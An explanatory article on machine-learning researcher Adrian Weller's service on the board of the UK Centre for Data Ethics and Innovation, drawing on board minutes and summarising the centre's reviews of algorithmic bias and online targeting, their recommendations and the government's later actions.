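# Adrian Weller on the board of the UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

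## What was the CDEI, and what did Adrian Weller do on its board?

The UK government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in 2018 to advise it on the use of data and artificial intelligence (AI). Adrian Weller, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, joined its board that November and sat on it, in two successive forms, for about four years. The CDEI's main work early in that period was two reviews, one of bias in algorithmic decision-making, where a computer model makes or informs a decision about a person, and one of online targeting, where companies use data about people to choose which posts, videos or adverts each of them sees.

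### An adviser without powers

The Chancellor of the Exchequer announced the centre in the autumn Budget of 2017. The following June, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) opened a twelve-week consultation on its role, which drew 104 responses, according to the Society for Computers and Law (SCL) in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched after Government publishes response* (2018). The ministerial foreword to the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) cited progress in diagnosing illness, running public services and tackling climate change, and presented the centre as a way for society to keep up. By November, the government had responded to the consultation with *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), which tied the plan to the Digital Charter, a wider programme for agreeing norms and rules for digital technology.

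The case for the centre was economic as well as ethical. In a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the government argued that ethics and innovation are compatible and that strong ethics can drive innovation. Jeremy Wright, then Digital Secretary, presented public confidence as the link between the two in the UK government's press release *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics*. The release also put the possible value of AI to the UK economy at up to £232 billion by 2030. The implied reasoning is that people will not use a technology they distrust, and without their use the economic gains will not follow.

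According to the press release, the CDEI's job was to find and anticipate gaps in how the country governed data and AI, set out good practice, and tell ministers where they needed new policy or regulation. Its first two projects, announced at the same time, were on online experiences and bias.

The CDEI could not make anyone follow its advice. SCL called it purely advisory and noted that it would not regulate industry. The centre did not yet have a statutory footing, meaning an Act of Parliament that fixed its existence and powers, although SCL wrote that it did. This was only a plan at that point. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, had reported in June 2018 that DCMS thought the centre should have such a footing. The *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* record that on 31 January 2019 the board was still considering a draft agreement with DCMS to cover the period before any Act.

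That draft gave ministers six months to respond to a recommendation. The board thought this was too long and asked staff to press DCMS for three months, the limit it understood to apply to parliamentary select committees. The Secretary of State also had to agree the CDEI's work programme before it could be published, according to the centre's minutes for 6 March 2019.

The centre also had no right to see a company's data. When the board asked in January 2019 how the centre would get access to the data and algorithms it planned to study in its bias review, staff proposed relying on partnerships with organisations in each sector. The weakness of that approach showed by 12 June 2019, when the board discussed a draft paper on smart speakers. The companies that made and sold the devices held some of the facts, and the minutes record a remark that the paper could be an example of why the centre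 needed powers to obtain information.

### The first board and its rules

Wright appointed the board after an open competition that DCMS ran over the summer of 2018. Roger Taylor, founder of the healthcare data firm Dr Foster, chaired it. Under him sat eleven members, few of them technologists:

- Edwina Dunn, founder of the customer-data company Dunnhumby
- Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher of information
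- Dame Patricia Hodgson, former chair of Ofcom, the communications regulator
- Susan Liautaud, founder of the Ethics Incubator, who taught public policy at Stanford
- Baroness (Kate) Rock and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, both members of the House of Lords committee on AI
- Richard Sargeant, of the company ASI Data Science
- Kriti Sharma, head of AI at the software firm Sage
- Dame Glenys Stacey, chief inspector of probation, who started in early 2019
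- Lord (Robert) Winston, the fertility scientist
- Adrian Weller

The UK government described Weller as a senior fellow in machine learning at Cambridge and programme director for AI at the Alan Turing Institute. Nobody else on the list held an academic post in machine learning.

The board settled how it would work at its first meeting, on 10 December 2018. According to the CDEI's minutes, a staff paper set out a form of collective responsibility, in which members could disagree freely in meetings but should all support the final decision. Members who wanted to say something publicly that did not align with the CDEI's view should notify the chair or secretariat in advance. These rules explain why so little of the board's later activity is attributed to individual members.

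The paper also proposed a quorum of two thirds and decisions by a simple majority of the quorum, and the board accepted both. For a board of twelve, counting the chair, that means a quorum of eight and a majority of five. A member could therefore be bound by a decision they had voted against, or one made at a meeting they had missed.

The board compromised on openness. The government had said that meetings should be open to the public as far as possible. The board decided to publish agendas and minutes and hold an open session at about two meetings a year, but it kept its papers private so that staff could give candid advice and share sensitive information. Readers of the minutes can therefore see what the board concluded about a report, but not the draft it discussed.

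### Weller's research and his place in the reviews

Weller researched fairness and transparency in machine learning. *Blind Justice*, a paper he published with Niki Kilbertus and four colleagues in 2018, the year of his appointment, addresses a difficulty in testing models for fairness. To check whether its model treats men and women alike, a company needs to know which customers are men and which are women, but customers may not want to reveal this and the company may not want to hold it.

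The paper proposes using secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to each other. Each user splits the sensitive attribute into two scrambled shares and sends one to the company and one to a regulator. Neither share reveals anything alone. The company and the regulator can run a joint calculation on both shares to learn whether the model passes a fairness test. The same technique can train a fair model from the start or check later that a given decision came from the approved model. The paper is evidence of what Weller knew when he joined the board, but not evidence that the CDEI drew on it.

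The CDEI put a few board members on a steering group for each of its reviews, on targeting and bias, and Weller had a place on both. The minutes for 31 January 2019 list Dunn, Hodgson, Stacey and Weller for the targeting group, and Sargeant and Sharma for the bias group, "with AW as a secondary member". So Weller, the board's academic specialist in algorithmic fairness, had the lesser place on the review closest to his research. The minutes do not define "secondary member" or explain the arrangement, and Weller had sent apologies for that meeting.

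Both groups were to meet first in early February 2019 and then about every six weeks. Their job was to give guidance, and one early task for the targeting group was to review plans for a public engagement exercise. Staff told the board in March that the groups would have no formal say over spending, and the full board signed off the reviews' interim reports on 18 July 2019.

The minutes' most specific record of what Weller did is from 6 March 2019. Ollie Buckley, who led the CDEI's staff, reported that the centre had commissioned literature reviews for both projects. Weller asked about the reviews' multidisciplinary nature and who was carrying them out, and the staff agreed to send him the academics' names. His question was sensible because "bias" means different things to a statistician, a lawyer and a sociologist, so the choice of reviewers could shape how the CDEI understood the problem.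 The minutes don't show whether his question changed anything.

### What the minutes leave out

Six weeks later, the board discussed the bias review again. According to the CDEI's minutes for 17 April 2019, the board said that fairness needs a precise definition and that trade-offs may be necessary. It also said that fairness should extend beyond protected characteristics, the traits such as race, sex or disability on which UK equality law forbids discrimination, to include socio-economic status. The minutes attribute these points to the board, not to individual members. Weller was at the meeting and the first point is common in his field, but a philosopher of information also attended and could have raised it.

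The CDEI's minutes sometimes identify members by their initials. In January 2020, they credit Hodgson with a comment on the tone of the targeting report. More often, they don't name the speaker, even when only one member gave an opinion. In January 2021, "some members" argued for making the CDEI a statutory body, perhaps answerable to Parliament. That May, "one member" suggested that online platforms, rather than the CDEI, should test ways to give users more choice. Weller attended both meetings and may have made either remark, but the minutes don't show who did.

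Few public statements by Weller about the CDEI exist to fill the gap. He may have made some for the launch of the bias report. The minutes record that on 26 November 2020, the day before the report came out, staff noted his role in the communications plan for the launch.

### Attendance, 2018 to 2021

Weller's attendance was patchy in the first year and steadier afterwards. He attended the first meeting, in December 2018, and those in March and April 2019, but sent apologies in January, in June and on 12 September 2019, when the board met in Edinburgh. On 18 July 2019 he joined by telephone and left after the board had approved the interim reports and told a DCMS official that it wanted a statutory footing soon, but before it agreed to set up a paid panel of technical experts. Staff had proposed the panel partly to avoid overstretching the board members with technical backgrounds.

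Weller probably did not attend the CDEI's meeting on 12 December 2019. The agenda lists him, Floridi and Sargeant under apologies. The minutes include all three in a single list of twelve names that does not separate those present from those absent, so it looks like a list of members rather than a record of who attended.

Weller appears regularly from 2020. He attended on 23 January and, after the pandemic moved the board online, on 30 April, 27 May and 26 November. The original appointment was for two years from 26 November 2018, but his term evidently ran longer, since staff reminded members in January 2021 that their terms would end in May. He was present on 20 May 2021, when Taylor thanked the board for its support and closed its last meeting.

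### The advisory board and Weller's departure

In September 2021 the government replaced the first board with an advisory board that had a narrower role. DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, a statement to Parliament, thanked several existing members for agreeing to continue and named Dunn as interim chair. The CDEI's *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021) described the new board as a mix of technical specialists and industry leaders. Four members of the first board attended the new board's first meeting on 27 October 2021: Dunn, Rock, Sargeant and Weller. The newcomers included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics. By January 2022 Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, had joined, so Weller was no longer the board's only machine-learning academic.

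Weller now served under different rules, set out in the CDEI's terms of reference for the board, *Advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021). Members served in a personal capacity for two years, with the option of a third, and were paid. They were not responsible for the final sign-off of publications. If the media identified them as board members, they had to make clear that their views were not necessarily the board's.

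The agenda for the board meeting on 25 January 2022 lists Weller as an attendee. He attended on 26 April and sent apologies on 26 July. His last recorded attendance was on 25 October 2022, when the board spent part of the meeting in small groups, one on AI assurance (tests, audits and certification meant to show whether an AI system works as claimed) and one on responsible access to data. The minutes do not record which group he joined.

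By the next meeting, on 7 March 2023, he had almost certainly left. The CDEI's minutes for that day don't list him as present or as having sent apologies, although they do record an apology from Clark. He is also missing from both lists for 20 June and for the final meeting, on 5 September 2023. The other three remaining members of the first board disappear from the minutes at the same time. One of them, Dunn (2023), announced in January in *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board* that her time was coming to a close and that Lawrence would chair the board in the interim. She did not mention Weller. All four had by then passed four years from their first appointment, which may be why they left together, though neither Dunn nor the minutes confirm it.

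The CDEI's *Advisory Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, a page of members' biographies marked "Updated 25 April 2022", seems to contradict this dating because it leaves Weller out. But he attended a meeting the next day, and the page lists Lawrence as interim chair, a post he took up only in 2023, so the date must be wrong for the text beneath it. The page also omits Jessica Lennard, who was still attending on 7 March 2023 and had dropped off the list by June, so the text probably dates from that spring or later. Weller's departure therefore falls between 25 October 2022 and 7 March 2023.

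## What did the review of algorithmic bias find, and what came of it?

The CDEI's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* came out on 27 November 2020, about eight months late. It found clear evidence that algorithms can entrench old biases or create new ones, but much weaker evidence on whether they are more biased than the people who used to make the same decisions. It advised organisations to measure bias in their decisions, whether people or algorithms made them, and asked the government to make public bodies disclose the algorithms they use. The government introduced a disclosure template in 2021 and, in 2025, a duty to disclose that covers only part of the public sector.

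### Four sectors

The review looks at decisions in recruitment, financial services, policing and local government that have a large effect on a person's life. In all four, interest in algorithms was growing and there was evidence of past bias. The CDEI chose them as a sample of the public and private sectors, not because it thought the risk was greatest there.

Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh led a summary of the academic and policy literature, and the CDEI issued an open call for evidence. Its staff interviewed banks, credit reference agencies and companies that make or use hiring software. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, studied policing for the review. Deltapoll polled the public, and the AI company Faculty compared technical methods for finding and reducing bias.

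The CDEI reported that most of the recruitment companies it interviewed checked their models for patterns linked to protected characteristics, but it was relying on the companies' word. It acknowledged that the lack of common standards made it hard to judge how good those checks were.

In recruitment, employers could buy algorithmic tools for every stage of hiring, from placing adverts to analysing video interviews. The main danger came from training these tools on data about a company's past staff. One firm's model treated the name Jared as a key sign of a successful applicant, and an Amazon system never got beyond development because tests showed it consistently marked down women's CVs. However, a tool would not have to be very fair to improve on human recruiters. The CDEI cited British research in which applicants from ethnic minorities had to send up to 60% more applications than white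 applicants to get a positive reply. Recruiters also collected more data on people's backgrounds than organisations in the other three sectors did, so they were better placed to notice bias.

Banks had long used statistics to decide whom to lend to. Most still preferred logistic regression to more advanced machine learning for credit scoring. Logistic regression is fairly simple, and staff can explain its results. Banks disagreed about collecting data on protected characteristics. One major bank knew its customers' sex and age and could test for bias on both, but many firms lacked the data to do the same.

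Police forces had few tools in operation, although 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using or developing software to predict where crime would happen. Officers and others told RUSI that they had no national guidance. The CDEI knew of no evidence that British police algorithms were racially biased, but it worried about the records used to train them. Home Office figures showed that police were 9.7 times more likely to stop and search Black people than white people. A model trained on such records may reflect where the police have looked rather than where crime happens. If commanders then send more officers to those places, the officers will record more offences there, and those records will reinforce the next version's predictions.

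Nobody knew how many councils used algorithms to help make decisions. The Guardian had counted at least 140 out of 408 with contracts for software to detect benefit fraud, identify children at risk or allocate school places. The Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University tried freedom of information requests, but a fifth of them were delayed or went unanswered. The CDEI thought many councils would gain more from improving their basic data than from buying predictive software.

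Deltapoll's figures suggest that the public was wary but not hostile. Before August 2020, 57% of people knew that organisations used algorithms to support decisions about them, and 19% of that group objected in principle to a "fair and accurate" algorithm helping to make them. By October, after a national row over exam grades, the figures were 62% and 23%. The CDEI saw no step change in attitudes. But the row had raised doubts about whether algorithms were fair and accurate, and respondents were asked about one that was both, so their answers are weak evidence that they trusted the algorithms actually in use.

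### How a model discriminates without knowing race or sex

Leaving race or sex out of a model does not stop it from discriminating, because other facts about a person can stand in for them. Suppose a bank trains a model on its past lending decisions and withholds the applicants' ethnicity but not their postcodes, which are correlated with ethnicity. If the bank's staff used to turn down more people from some ethnic groups, the model will associate certain postcodes with refusal and keep refusing people who live there.

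Under the Equality Act 2010 this may be indirect discrimination, where a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. An insurer that uses postcodes, for example, might be able to justify doing so by showing that postcode affects risk.

Algorithmic bias is older than modern machine learning. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found a British medical school guilty of discrimination because the program it used to choose applicants for interview was biased against women and people with non-European names. The school had built the program to match its human selectors, and it agreed with them 90–95% of the time. The CDEI observed that the selectors' own bias would probably never have been discovered without the program.

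An organisation can find bias like this only if it knows who belongs to which group, so the CDEI urged many more organisations to collect data on protected characteristics. It wanted them to keep this data out of their decisions and use it afterwards to compare outcomes. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use sensitive data to monitor equality of treatment, though not to make decisions about individuals. Several organisations had wrongly told the CDEI that data protection law forbade such monitoring.

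A company that looks for bias does face other obstacles. It may create evidence against itself, and customers may not want to answer the questions. Polling on customers' willingness was encouraging, at least for recruitment. In a blog post on the day of publication, the CDEI (2020) reported that support for using data on age or ethnicity to tackle bias in hiring exceeded opposition by 59 percentage points. For data on sex, the margin was 39 points.

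The CDEI also suggested that a trusted third party, such as a regulator or the Office for National Statistics, could hold the data and use it to test companies' algorithms without sharing it with the companies. Weller's paper *Blind Justice* describes a similar scheme.

### Why fairness measures conflict

An organisation that has the data must still decide what to measure. Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness, and Faculty identified four that developers could most easily apply. Two of these show why the choice is difficult. Demographic parity requires a model to select the same proportion of each group. Equalised odds requires that qualified people have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to, and that the same holds among unqualified people.

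Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to an employer with 90 places. Of these, 60 people in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. The employer could use a perfect selector, which picks every qualified person and nobody else, or take the best 45 people from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| **Perfect selector:** people selected | 60 | 30 |
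| **Equal numbers:** people selected | 45 | 45 |
| Qualified people rejected | 15 | 0 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 0 | 15 |

The perfect selector satisfies equalised odds, but it takes 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so it fails demographic parity. Taking equal numbers from each group achieves demographic parity, but the chances of selection then differ between equally qualified people, which violates equalised odds. A qualified person has a 75% chance in group A and a 100% chance in group B, while an unqualified person has no chance in group A and about a 21% chance (15 out of 70) in group B.

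Better software would not resolve this conflict, which arises because a larger share of group A is qualified. As long as that is true, the employer can satisfy both measures only by giving qualified and unqualified people the same chance, for instance by drawing lots. The example also assumes that the standard for being "qualified" is fair. If the employer's test favours group A, or if people in group B have had fewer chances to gain the qualification, the perfect selector will reproduce that unfairness. The CDEI made the same criticism of equalised odds.

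Its real example was COMPAS, a program used in the American justice system to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate. But the news organisation ProPublica pointed out that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were about twice as likely as white people to have a medium or high score. When recorded reoffending rates differ between groups, a program cannot fully remove this disparity without making its scores mean different things for different groups.

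British law narrows the choice further. If A and B were men and women, an employer who took 45 from each would turn away 15 qualified men because of their sex. The Equality Act generally forbids that, even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. Many fairness tools came from the United States, where the rules are different, and the CDEI warned British organisations not to assume that using them was lawful.

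### The recommendations

The report makes 17 recommendations to government and regulators, as well as giving advice to industry. The CDEI led its press release with three proposals:

- The government should require all public sector organisations to be open about algorithms that affect significant decisions about individuals.
- Organisations should actively use data to identify and reduce bias.
- The government should issue guidance on how the Equality Act applies to algorithms, including which methods of reducing bias are lawful.

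The first proposal would require public bodies to publish how they decided to use an algorithm, what type it was, where it fitted into the wider decision and what they had done to treat people fairly. This would apply only where the algorithm had a significant influence on the decision.

The Court of Appeal had strengthened the case for checking algorithms that summer. It found that South Wales Police had failed in its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The court reached this finding even though there was no evidence that the software was biased.

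The CDEI thought existing regulators could deal with algorithmic bias under existing law, provided they built up their skills and worked together, and it did not ask for a new regulator or Act of Parliament. It asked the government to decide who would coordinate the work, and suggested central government, one of the regulators or the CDEI itself.

### The delay, the exams dispute and Weller's part in the launch

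In January 2020 the board expected to approve a final draft in March. On 19 March, according to the CDEI's minutes, it agreed to postpone publication because of the pandemic but wanted the report ready to publish at any point. The report was probably less ready than that suggests, because its chapter on reducing bias draws on Faculty's comparison of methods. That work had recently begun, according to the minutes, when Faculty presented it to the board on 30 April.

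A dispute then arose over school exam grades. Governments across the UK had cancelled exams and replaced them with teachers' assessments, which exam bodies adjusted statistically to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Critics said this algorithm disadvantaged poorer pupils, and the authorities eventually scrapped its results, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Bias in algorithmic decision making* (2020).

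Two members of the CDEI's board had ties to Ofqual, the exam regulator responsible for the grading system in England. Roger Taylor chaired both organisations. Glenys Stacey, who had run Ofqual until 2016, returned in August 2020 as its acting chief regulator. Both attended the meeting on 24 September at which the CDEI's board agreed to publish the review as soon as possible. The minutes record "a number of new interests declared" but don't identify them or mention the exams.

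The published report includes a short case study of the dispute. It lists five kinds of fairness, including consistency between year groups and grades that reflected each pupil's own ability, but reaches no conclusion on whether the grading system achieved them. The CDEI explained that it had finished its main work before the results came out.

Weller was the only board member the CDEI quoted in its press release, despite his secondary place on the review's steering group. This was presumably the role in the communications plan that staff had mentioned to the board the day before. He called for government, regulators and industry to work with experts from different disciplines and with the public so that "algorithms are used to promote fairness, not undermine it". The board used almost the same phrase in its joint preface to the report, so he was probably delivering an agreed message. He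 also said that good use of data could help to correct historical unfairness, another theme of the preface.

Weller was still presenting the review the following spring. *Review into Bias in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Macdonald, Ahamat and Weller, 2021), a set of slides dated 12 March 2021, lists him alongside two CDEI policy advisers. The slides give several reasons for making transparency compulsory. Individual teams find it hard to be open, and openness improves the quality of the work. Government already publishes comparable information about human decisions, such as caseworkers' manuals, and it can use its buying power to influence what suppliers do elsewhere. The slides present the CDEI's position, but they link Weller to the details of the recommendation more closely than the press quotation does.

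### Was "bias" too narrow?

One of the review's three independent advisers criticised its remit on the day it was published, in *Reviewing bias is welcome, but stopping the amplification of historic inequalities* (2020), from the Institute for the Future of Work, a research organisation. The Ada Lovelace Institute also published the response, as *Accountability for algorithms* (2020). The adviser welcomed many of the review's conclusions but thought they did not go far enough, and blamed terms of reference that centred on the word "bias", which people mainly associate with individual prejudice. On this view, a reviewer looking for prejudice can miss how an algorithm perpetuates existing inequalities when nobody involved is prejudiced.

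The board had similar doubts. In January 2020 it asked for a wider and more positive framework that went beyond bias, according to the CDEI's minutes. In September it wanted the report to make clear that an unbiased technology is not necessarily fair or ethical, although freedom from bias is critical. The final text makes this distinction, stating that a fair decision must also be reasonable, not arbitrary, and respectful of a person's circumstances. The CDEI also used "bias" more broadly than the adviser feared, to cover any systematic skew with unfair results, including one inherited from past inequality.

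The adviser's criticism was still justified, because the remit limited what the CDEI looked into. The CDEI did not examine arbitrary and unreasonable decisions, or whether hiring tools can predict who will do a job well. A tool that scored applicants on something irrelevant might reject people of every sex and ethnicity at the same rate and still be unfair to all of them.

### What the government did

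The CDEI said the government had committed to responding to the review. The government acted most visibly on transparency. The CDEI worked with the Government Digital Service on a pilot, and in November 2021 the government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to describe which algorithmic tools they use, how and why.

The standard became mandatory in 2025 for central government departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers), according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article published on the OECD's AI website in April 2026. The CDEI had recommended such a duty more than four years earlier. The government last updated its policy on the standard's scope and exemptions in December 2024, according to the Digital Government Hub's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* (2025).

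Departments also promised to publish a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025, and they did so by the end of that year. By April 2026 there were 125 records in all. That total is hard to judge because outsiders cannot tell how many tools the departments failed to identify.

The duty is also narrower than the one the CDEI proposed, which would have covered the whole public sector. It excludes councils and police forces, although these were two of the four sectors in the review and the CDEI had struggled to find out what algorithms either was using. Some take part anyway, and in June 2026 the government's online register, *Algorithmic transparency records*, listed nine councils, West Midlands Police and a joint entry for the Hampshire and Thames Valley forces. Campaigners remain dissatisfied, and in September 2026 the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation,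 called public sector AI opaque and unaccountable in *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*.

The CDEI returned to bias in October 2023, after Weller had left, when it opened the Fairness Innovation Challenge with Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. The challenge offered up to £400,000 for projects to tackle bias in AI systems. It addressed the shortage the review had identified of practical methods that suited British law, but the sum was small for a problem found across the economy.

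The government has made less progress on coordination. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026 by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, found that many existing laws may apply to AI systems but that the overall picture is "patchy and confused". It also found that no single body coordinates regulation. The CDEI had asked the government almost six years earlier to decide who should do this.

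## What did the review of online targeting recommend, and what came of it?

The CDEI published the final report of its review of online targeting, *Online targeting* (2020), on 4 February 2020, nearly ten months before it finished its review of bias. The report recommended a regulator to oversee the systems that choose what people see online, access to platforms' data for independent researchers, public archives of certain adverts, and more control for users. It did not propose banning any form of targeting. Parliament gave much of the oversight to Ofcom, the communications regulator, in the Online Safety Act 2023, though the Act covers few adverts. In 2025 ministers gained a power to open up platforms' data to researchers, but by June 2026 they had published no plan for using it. The government left advert archives to the platforms.

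### How a targeting system works

A targeting system works in a loop. A video site, for example, first records what each person watches, likes and shares. It may add data from other companies' apps and websites, where large platforms place tracking code.

A model then uses these records to predict how the person will respond to each available video. One method, content-based filtering, suggests videos similar to those the person has watched. Another, collaborative filtering, suggests videos watched by people with similar habits. The site ranks the videos by predicted response and shows the top few. It then records what the person does and uses that to make the next predictions.

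The company decides what the system should maximise. A company that wants to grow fast may choose clicks, while one that wants people to stay for years may choose time spent on each item. The system can link items without understanding their content. In an example from the CDEI, many people who watch a recipe for Thai red curry go on to one for green curry, so the system links the two. If enough of them went on to videos of funny cats, it would link those to curry as well. The system can lead people to increasingly extreme material in the same way, and nothing in the data marks that material as harmful unless someone has labelled it.

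Adverts work similarly, except that the advertiser helps to choose the audience. It can describe the people it wants by age, place or interests, or upload a list of its customers and ask for "lookalikes". Facebook could find the 1% of its users who most resembled the customers on such a list. Good recommendations also help with advertising, because they keep people on a site for longer, which gives the site more data about them and more chances to show them adverts.

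### What the public wanted

David Beer of the University of York led a summary of the academic literature for the review. Earlier surveys had found that few people understood targeting and that they liked it less once they did. In one survey, the share of people who found the technology behind online adverts acceptable fell from 63% to 36% after an explanation of how it worked.

The *CDEI Review of online targeting* describes how the polling company Ipsos MORI studied public opinion in two ways. In June and July 2019, 147 people in seven places across Great Britain each spent two days learning about targeting and discussing it. Online surveys of about 2,200 people aged 16 to 75 followed in December and January. The discussions show how people's opinions change as they learn more, and the surveys show how common those opinions are, although they leave out adults over 75 and people who are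 not online.

Most people in the discussions valued targeting because it helped them find things. In the surveys, 68% accepted music recommendations and 54% accepted personalised adverts. Their answers depended heavily on who was targeting people and why. For example, 82% accepted the NHS targeting people to encourage them to have a flu jab, but only 19% accepted a gambling company targeting likely customers.

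People mainly feared that targeting would exploit the vulnerable. Participants rarely considered themselves vulnerable at first, but some came to think that a system might detect a temporary weakness, such as bereavement. They also felt powerless. Only 36% of those surveyed believed they had meaningful control over targeting, and only 33% trusted companies to do what users asked through their settings. When participants tried to change their settings on major platforms, most struggled and some failed.

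When asked who should oversee targeting, 61% of respondents chose an independent regulator and 17% preferred self-regulation. Participants in the discussions wanted the government to make platforms change, but worried that too much state power would restrict what people could say and read.

### Evidence of harm, and gaps in the law

The public's concern about targeting was stronger than the evidence that it caused harm. In one set of experiments, people were 40% more likely to click on adverts matched to personality traits inferred from their Facebook data, and 50% more likely to buy. But studies disagreed about whether recommendations trap people in "filter bubbles" of similar opinions, and doctors could not say whether social media caused poor mental health or was only correlated with it. The CDEI noted that the platforms held most of the data that could settle such questions. Its case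 for regulation therefore relied more on the risk of leaving such powerful systems without outside scrutiny than on proven harm.

The CDEI also studied eight regulators and found that none was responsible for overseeing targeting as a whole. They covered data protection, competition, advertising, communications, finance, gambling, elections and equality. The Electoral Commission could not make platforms reveal how campaigns targeted their adverts, and its largest fine was £20,000. The Advertising Standards Authority, an industry-funded body, had no power to demand information and relied on platforms to provide it.

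The board had pressed staff on some of these gaps. According to the CDEI's minutes for January 2019, it wanted to keep political campaigning in the review, and in April it asked for more on elections. It reasoned that opponents cannot easily challenge a targeted campaign, because they may not know what it is telling voters. In June the board discussed how far data protection law could govern targeting, and asked for a balance between more information and control for individuals and demands on the organisations that target them. Weller, a full member of the review's steering group, attended only the April meeting of these three.

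In its final report, the CDEI argued that data protection law relies heavily on consent, but that few people read the terms or change the default settings. Even informed consent has limits, because someone may be happy with every video a site recommends without having agreed to the effect of watching hundreds of them. The CDEI concluded that users needed better controls and that platforms should have duties of their own.

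### The recommendations and the reasons for them

The government was already planning a regulator for online harms, and the CDEI wanted the regulator's remit to include targeting. A code of practice would require platforms to assess the risks of their systems, record their decisions about those risks, and report how many views came from recommendations. The CDEI preferred this to rules about individual posts because the harm often depends on distribution. A conspiracy video poses little risk if ten people see it, but much more if a site recommends it to millions of people its model identifies as likely to watch. The CDEI wanted the same regime to cover adverts, since small advertisers had less reason than big brands to fear bad publicity from the Advertising Standards Authority.

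Researchers needed a legal right of access because voluntary schemes had disappointed. In 2018 Facebook agreed to share data with academics through a partnership, Social Science One, but then withheld much of what it had promised. It cited privacy, a reason the researchers disputed. Under the CDEI's plan, an independent body would vet each project, and platforms could appeal. Only university researchers with ethical approval could apply, and they would work on data with identifying details removed.

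The proposed archives would cover three kinds of advert, each for a different reason:

- **Political adverts**, so that journalists and opponents could check claims made to small groups of voters. The archive would show who paid, how much they spent, whom they targeted and who saw the advert.
- **Adverts for jobs, credit and housing**, because people cannot complain about an advert they never saw. Figures on the age and sex of those who did see it could reveal discrimination.
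- **Adverts for age-restricted products**, such as alcohol and gambling, so that outsiders could check whether children were seeing them.

The CDEI backed a duty proposed by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to design privacy choices fairly and test whether users understood them. It also supported "data intermediaries", organisations that would manage a person's data and preferences across many sites, because few people have time to do this site by site. Attempts to set up such organisations had so far had little success.

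### The case against regulation

The main objection concerned free expression. A 2018 German law gave platforms 24 hours to remove plainly illegal posts after a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. Critics said this encouraged platforms to delete lawful posts as a precaution, and some also feared that such laws helped authoritarian governments justify censorship. The CDEI replied that its code would govern how platforms distribute content, not what people may publish. It wanted the regulator to have a legal duty to protect free expression and privacy, and it opposed any incentive to remove legal content.

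This reply is only partly convincing, because ranking also affects who gets heard. The CDEI itself cited the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri. Users discussed them widely on Twitter, which then had a chronological feed, while Facebook's algorithm gave them little prominence. If a regulator pushed platforms to demote harmful posts, lawful posts could also lose prominence, and their authors might never notice. The CDEI's proposal that platforms disclose their ranking policies would make this easier to detect but would not prevent it.

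In its *Response to Interim Report*, sent to the CMA in 2020, the CDEI supported more competition but doubted that it would make platforms deal with these risks without new regulation, at least in the short term. Platforms might compete on safety to keep users who could otherwise leave, but they might also compete to hold people's attention. To limit the cost to smaller companies, the CDEI wanted the regulator to concentrate on platforms with a large reach and a lot of data.

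### What became law

The government had promised to respond within six months but took seventeen. In his *Letter to CDEI Chair Roger Taylor* (2021), Digital Secretary Oliver Dowden wrote that the CDEI's work had "helped to significantly inform" online safety policy. That is evidence of some influence, but Dowden was thanking a departing chair and did not credit the review with any particular clause. The government had already proposed an online harms regulator in 2019, before the review reported. The UK government's *Appendix B* (2021), attached to the letter, described the review and the policy work as running in parallel.

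| CDEI recommendation | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate targeting systems | Ofcom oversees them, mainly for illegal content and harm to children | Diluted |
| Include adverts | The Online Safety Act covers only fraudulent adverts, on the largest services | Diluted |
| Let outside experts examine platforms for the regulator | Ofcom can require a report from a "skilled person" | Adopted |
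| Give researchers access to data | Ministers may create a scheme but need not | Diluted |
| Require public advert archives | The government left them voluntary | Lapsed |
| Label political adverts | Campaigners must say who is behind an advert, but not how they targeted it | Diluted |
| Coordinate regulators | Three regulators formed a joint forum, which a fourth later joined | Adopted |

The Online Safety Act follows the CDEI's approach by covering systems as well as individual posts. Companies must consider how their algorithms could expose users to illegal content and, where children are likely to use the service, to content that could harm them. Ofcom's codes on protecting children took effect in July 2025. Under these codes, services with a significant risk of content harmful to children should keep the most harmful kinds, such as posts that promote suicide or eating disorders, out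 of children's recommendations.

The rules for adults are much weaker. The 2021 draft would have made the largest companies assess the risk from legal content harmful to adults, but ministers dropped those duties in 2022 after objections about free speech. The Act therefore largely does not cover feeds that steer adults towards lawful conspiracy videos, which the CDEI had used as an example of why distribution matters. According to the law firm Wiggin in *Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms*, Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee later found "major holes" in the online safety regime and called it "already out of date".

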